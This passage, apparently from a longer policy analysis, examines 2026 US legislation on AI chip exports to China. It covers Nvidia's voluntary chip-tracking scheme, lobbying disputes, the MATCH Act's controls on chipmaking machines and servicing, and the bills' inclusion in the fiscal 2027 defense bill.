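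No one outside Nvidia supervises the scheme. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls in November. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, but the company has not yet filled the post. The chief security officer and a new vice president for national security will report to Huang, which could deepen concerns about Nvidia's governance, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). An officer who wanted to cut off a large customer could have to persuade Huang, whose company would lose the sales.

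### What the other companies stand to gain

Like Nvidia, AMD has an interest in selling to China, and BIS has approved about 225,000 AMD chips for buyers there. The Senate's April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel those licenses for any chips not yet shipped. Both companies argue that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and deprive American industry of a large market. They would profit if Congress believed this, which is a reason to check the argument against other evidence but doesn't make it wrong. Huawei's shortage of memory in 2026 weakens their argument for the next few years.

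Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called on-chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. A trade association lets companies oppose a bill without each having to defend its position in public. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Representative Bill Foster's account that the company had privately assured him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

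Large American cloud companies could gain from the bills. Microsoft endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. If Microsoft qualified for the bill's exemption from licensing, it would have a considerable advantage over smaller foreign companies. A Malaysian competitor, for example, would still need a license for each shipment and would also have to run Nvidia's software. Microsoft may also have security reasons for supporting the bill.

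Among AI developers, Anthropic has campaigned hardest for limits. Khawam reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if they had less computing power. It also buys a lot of computing power and might get chips sooner if fewer went to China. But Amodei also asks Congress for measures that commercial interest does not explain. According to Axios, he wants a law on AI transparency, which would presumably bind Anthropic, and higher taxes on very rich AI executives.

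GeoComply, which sells location checks, could win contracts if Commerce required timed replies, but would gain little if Commerce accepted yearly visits by auditors. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free, so an independent vendor would probably need a rule barring companies from verifying the chips they sell.

### The $5 million claim

At the Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. According to Eastland, Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it "detrimental," though he had used the word in front of reporters a year earlier.

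Nvidia certainly lobbied against GAIN, but the $5 million figure comes from Banks. Lobbying disclosures would not show whether it is correct, because companies report their total spending for each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Even if Banks is right, the sum is small compared with the business at stake. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, nearly 500 times as much.

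### Who was behind the January posts?

About a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act on January 15, 2026, a few days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. Their posts appeared within 27 hours, according to Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*.

Model Republic printed the posts, and at least some of the people who wrote them were very probably working from a shared text. Seven posts used a version of the phrase "strip Trump of his" power or authority. Two contained the words "Democrats and their Deep State partners," and two misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, a mistake that two people are unlikely to make independently. One post said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, although a Republican had introduced it and every cosponsor at the time was a Republican.

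It is much less certain that anyone paid them. Several of the accounts had apparently joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a public relations firm that reportedly paid influencers $1,000 or more per post in 2025 to defend letting people buy soda with food stamps. Two had acknowledged being paid to promote a film the firm was marketing. But Model Republic said it did not know whether Influenceable had organized the posts about the chip bill, and that political allies might simply have shared talking points. In a later article, Johnston called the firm's involvement "likely" without citing new evidence.

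The evidence linking the posts to Nvidia is weaker still. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, accused Huang of using "paid minions." Nvidia had a motive, since the bill threatened its sales, but so did AMD, and nobody has published a contract or record of payment connecting either company to the posts. Nvidia did not answer Model Republic's questions, which the newsletter sent on a Friday night. The posts did the bill little harm in committee, where it passed 42 to 2.

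### Could oversight rest on the companies?

The best argument for voluntary measures is speed. Nvidia could write tracking into its sales terms now, while Commerce would have a year to finish its rule. Nvidia also designs the chips and their built-in software, so it can fix a weakness without waiting for an official to understand it. Operators have their own reason to keep the software running, because it warns them about failing chips.

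But Nvidia earns as much from a chip that goes on to Shenzhen as from one that stays in Malaysia. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a claim by the short-seller Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, partly through smuggling. Culper profits when Nvidia's share price falls, so its number needs better evidence. Even if the true share is much smaller, Nvidia could lose a customer whenever it finds a diverted chip. It could also face legal trouble, because a company that collects location data every day will struggle to claim later that it did not know where its chips were. Nvidia therefore has a reason to collect less data, or to avoid examining it closely, once Congress turns to other matters.

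Competition also weakens a voluntary scheme, because a buyer that dislikes Nvidia's tracking could buy from AMD, which Nvidia's sales terms do not bind. A legal requirement would apply to both companies, so Nvidia now has some reason to want one.

A mandate could still be weaker than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, since the June text would let Commerce accept audits scheduled in advance. Commerce would do better to let companies use the software, provided that outside experts test it, customers cannot delete the records, and BIS receives an automatic alert when a group of chips stops reporting. Older chips that cannot sign their readings would also need inspections.

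The Megaspeed case partly supports the companies, because Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list well before Commerce blacklisted it. But if Megaspeed kept buying the chips, as Chris McGuire says, the list had an obvious weakness. Nvidia's chips usually reach buyers through server makers and resellers, and Nvidia's list, unlike the Entity List, did not legally bind them.

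## The 2027 defense bill: how three chip bills came to be combined

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip bills into the final National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. According to Eastland, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. The three are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would press US allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. As of December 5, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the NDAA, and neither chamber had voted on it.

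### A Senate package and a House bill without it

In June 2026 the sponsors offered all three bills as amendments to the House's version of the defense bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on July 22 by 219 to 206, largely along party lines. That version contained no comparable limits on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

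The sponsors did better in the Senate. On July 14, news broke that all three bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators assemble before debate begins. According to the news report, which Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, but the administration had not taken a public position on any of them.

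That same day, Democrats stopped the Senate from starting debate on the defense bill because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. On November 23, the chip restrictions were still in a proposed Senate amendment.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act mainly concerns chipmaking machines such as deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Chinese plants use DUV scanners to make advanced chips because they cannot buy the newer extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier of these scanners, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other important chipmaking tools.

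Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, leads the House bill. Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim introduced the Senate version, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was among its first cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026). The original bill would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies for restrictions and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

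Baumgartner's April committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days. It also lets the Commerce and State departments decide more of the list of machines and factories. They would look for "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning equipment that no country of concern makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

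Some equipment would go on the list automatically, including any tool that the United States or an allied supplier country already refuses by default to license for export to a country of concern. For example, if the United States refused to license an etching machine and Japan did not, Japan would have to adopt the stricter policy.

The bill has tougher rules for certain factories in China, including those that make advanced chips and factories run by Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. These companies could therefore lose access to foreign lasers and optics as well as finished machines. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an, are exempt.

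Suppose the president signs the April text on December 18, 2026, and ASML wants to sell a DUV scanner to SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips. American diplomats would immediately have to start asking the Dutch government to restrict such sales. If the Netherlands had not done so by August 15, 2027, Commerce would have to impose American controls on the scanner. ASML would then need a US license, which Commerce would refuse by default.

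The bill would let Commerce claim authority over a foreign machine that contains any controlled American content, even a minimal share. It could also claim authority over a machine containing chips presumably made with American software or tools. Few modern machines could avoid both tests. Commerce could also withhold American parts that ASML needs.

The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps toward its own controls. The United States could lift its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

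Under one clause, nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt "unilateral controls" that allied controls do not match in practice. The drafters probably wanted to protect American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign competitors. But officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could cite the clause as a reason to do nothing, and the bill exempts their decision from ordinary court review.

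### The rule on servicing

A ban on new sales would leave China with the machines it has already bought. These need constant servicing by engineers from the companies that built them, and FDD Action argues that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, the servicing rule could affect Chinese production sooner than the limits on sales.

It is also the part that negotiators have softened. Earlier provisions would have stopped ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the company will now be able to apply for US permission, according to Eastland. The April House text already required a license instead of imposing a ban. It defines servicing broadly enough to include remote advice, training and software updates.

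A license requirement could be almost as strict as a ban or have little effect, depending on how officials review applications. The April text sets a presumption of denial for sales, but it is less clear about servicing. Officials would have to certify that they and their allied counterparts review servicing applications "under the same standard." That could mean the same presumption of denial, or only that the US and its allies must treat applications alike. If the final text keeps this wording, Commerce could approve most repairs without clearly breaking the law.

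### What allies would have to give up

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Dutch government would have to restrict some of those sales or let the United States do it, and Japan would face the same choice over Tokyo Electron.

The first published version of the Senate bill described a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best and most sustainable solution. Baumgartner made some concessions to allies in the version he offered to the House in June. American officials would have to consult allies when listing equipment, and could keep reports on each country's cooperation confidential. Confidentiality might help a government that does not want to be seen giving in to Washington.

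An ally that cooperated would keep control of its own licenses, but its companies would lose about as many sales as if it had refused. A government that feared Chinese retaliation might therefore prefer to refuse and let Washington take the blame. Over time, the rule on American content would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to remove American parts from their machines, as European satellite makers did after 1998. That would take years for something as complex as a lithography machine, and the rule on chips made with American technology would be harder to escape.

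### Why limit machines as well as chips?

Supporters argue for restricting both chips and chipmaking machines because either restriction could fail without the other. If the United States stopped selling chips but China could still buy enough machines, Huawei could expand production to fill the gap. If the United States and its allies stopped selling only the machines, Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia the computing power that Chinese factories could not supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed all three bills, says the MATCH Act would keep Chinese production from canceling out the chip controls, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

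Huawei's recent growth makes this argument more pressing. The company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. Huawei had planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in the whole year, according to Bloomberg. The shipments may include weaker models or chips from existing stock, so they do not show that Huawei has overcome its memory shortage. But a ban on American chips will achieve less if Huawei's output keeps rising at that rate.

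Jensen Huang's main objection to chip controls is that they give Huawei a protected market. The MATCH Act partly addresses this, because Huawei could not use its extra revenue to buy the best foreign chipmaking machines. But the same objection applies to controls on the machines. Chinese factories that could no longer buy from ASML would have to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which would gain customers and experience. The bill would also restrict these toolmakers' access to foreign parts to hold them back, so its success depends on how quickly they can make the parts themselves.

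A ban on chip sales also works faster than a ban on machines. It reduces China's supply as soon as shipments stop, while a ban on machines mostly limits factories that China has yet to build or expand. China could also stockpile machines during the eight months of talks with allies, a risk noted in the bill.

### How the mood changed in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Five days later, Huang admitted the affair with Megaspeed's former chief. Sponsors from both parties then called for adding the chip bills to the NDAA. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work for the restrictions, and Republican Speaker Mike Johnson also supported adding them, according to Lau and colleagues. The Business Times reported that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said new limits were highly likely.

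The White House had also begun to take part. Brian Mast revealed that the White House had added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers. Officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times. Republican Senator Dave McCormick backed the remote-access provisions, which remain in the bill.

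The drafts kept changing during the month. Lau and colleagues describe a November version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. According to Eastland, the version Scott approved would block those sales for at least 18 months. Negotiators may have shortened the ban, or the two accounts may cover different clauses of the same text. Lawmakers also circulated language from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, which is not among the three that leaders cleared.

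### When the duties would begin

The dates below assume that the president signs the defense bill on December 18, 2026, and that the final text keeps the deadlines in the June House versions of the Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Even "minimal changes" could alter some dates. The length of the chip ban comes from Eastland's report.

| Date | What happens | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | The ban on licenses for Blackwell-class chips and the talks with allies begin | AI OVERWATCH; MATCH |
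| March 2027 | Officials finish their first review of equipment and factories | MATCH |
| April 2027 | Officials report to Congress on the talks | MATCH |
| July 2027 | Commerce recommends ways to check on exported chips | Chip Security |
| August 2027 | The allies' deadline passes and US controls follow | MATCH |
| October 2027 | The allies' deadline passes if Commerce has extended it | MATCH |
| December 2027 | Commerce's final rule on checking chips is due | Chip Security |
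| June 2028 | The ban on Blackwell-class chips could end | AI OVERWATCH |
| December 2031 | The act expires | MATCH |

The chip ban would have little immediate effect on sales, because BIS already keeps Blackwells out of China. The Commerce Department would have to do most of the other work in 2027, writing the tracking rule while negotiating with allies.

### Why these bills got further than GAIN

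In one respect the GAIN AI Act was in a stronger position in 2025, because the Senate had passed it as part of its defense bill. Negotiators then removed it with no visible loss of votes. The final version passed the Senate 77–20, the same margin as before, and the House 312–112, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

The White House's position was probably the most important difference. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's effort to remove GAIN from the bill. In 2026 it proposed additions to one of the chip bills and commented on another. The AI OVERWATCH Act was also easier for Trump to accept in one respect, because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, whereas GAIN could have blocked H20 sales that the administration had just allowed.

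The scandal weakened Nvidia, the bills' most effective opponent. But it is only part of the explanation, because senior senators had put all three bills in their package more than three months before the scandal became public. It probably did more to keep the bills in during the final negotiations, where GAIN had failed. The election also gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms in December, while they still controlled both chambers, instead of leaving them to Democrats in January.

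### Do chip controls belong in a defense bill?

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite controls, argues in Townhall for a "clean" NDAA that deals only with the military. Congress also put the satellite controls in a defense bill, and Tiahrt points out that reforming them took nearly 15 years. By then the Defense and State departments had concluded that the controls were harming American industry and security, but officials could not change them without a new law. Tiahrt would rather focus enforcement on prohibited buyers and the intermediaries who supply them.

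The warning about outdated laws is sound, but the drafters have partly addressed it. The MATCH Act would expire after five years, and Commerce could waive parts of the Chip Security Act. Regulating trade does not by itself make export controls out of place in a defense bill, since Congress passed ECRA in one NDAA and loosened the satellite controls in another.

A better objection is that members cannot vote on the chip measures separately. Last year's defense law was more than 3,000 pages. A member who supports tracking chips but opposes pressuring the Netherlands will have to accept both or vote against the whole defense bill. Committee votes on the individual bills reduce this problem only a little, because negotiators have since changed the texts.

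Beijing also objects to using the defense bill. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the NDAA a domestic matter but rejected "inserting negative content about China," according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu said disrupting supply chains would benefit no one. China has an obvious interest in keeping access to the machines, but the warning is plausible for companies such as ASML that would lose Chinese customers.

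### Would Trump sign it?

Trump has not publicly endorsed the three bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. This somewhat overstates the pressure, since the NDAA authorizes spending but separate laws provide the money, and Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal 2021. Still, a veto would be awkward because he would be rejecting an entire defense bill to oppose a ban on Blackwell sales, which he says he supports.

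If Trump vetoed the bill, the House would need 290 votes to override him, with every member voting. Last year's final bill got more than that, but this year's House version got only 219. The final text would need many more Democratic votes to survive a veto.

Disputes unrelated to chips may be the greater danger to the chip measures. Twelve senators, including Elizabeth Warren, want to remove provisions for closer military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Warren is also a lead sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, so she may have to choose between opposing the Israel provisions and voting for her own bill. If Congress does not finish the NDAA before the new members take office on January 3, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the chip bills.
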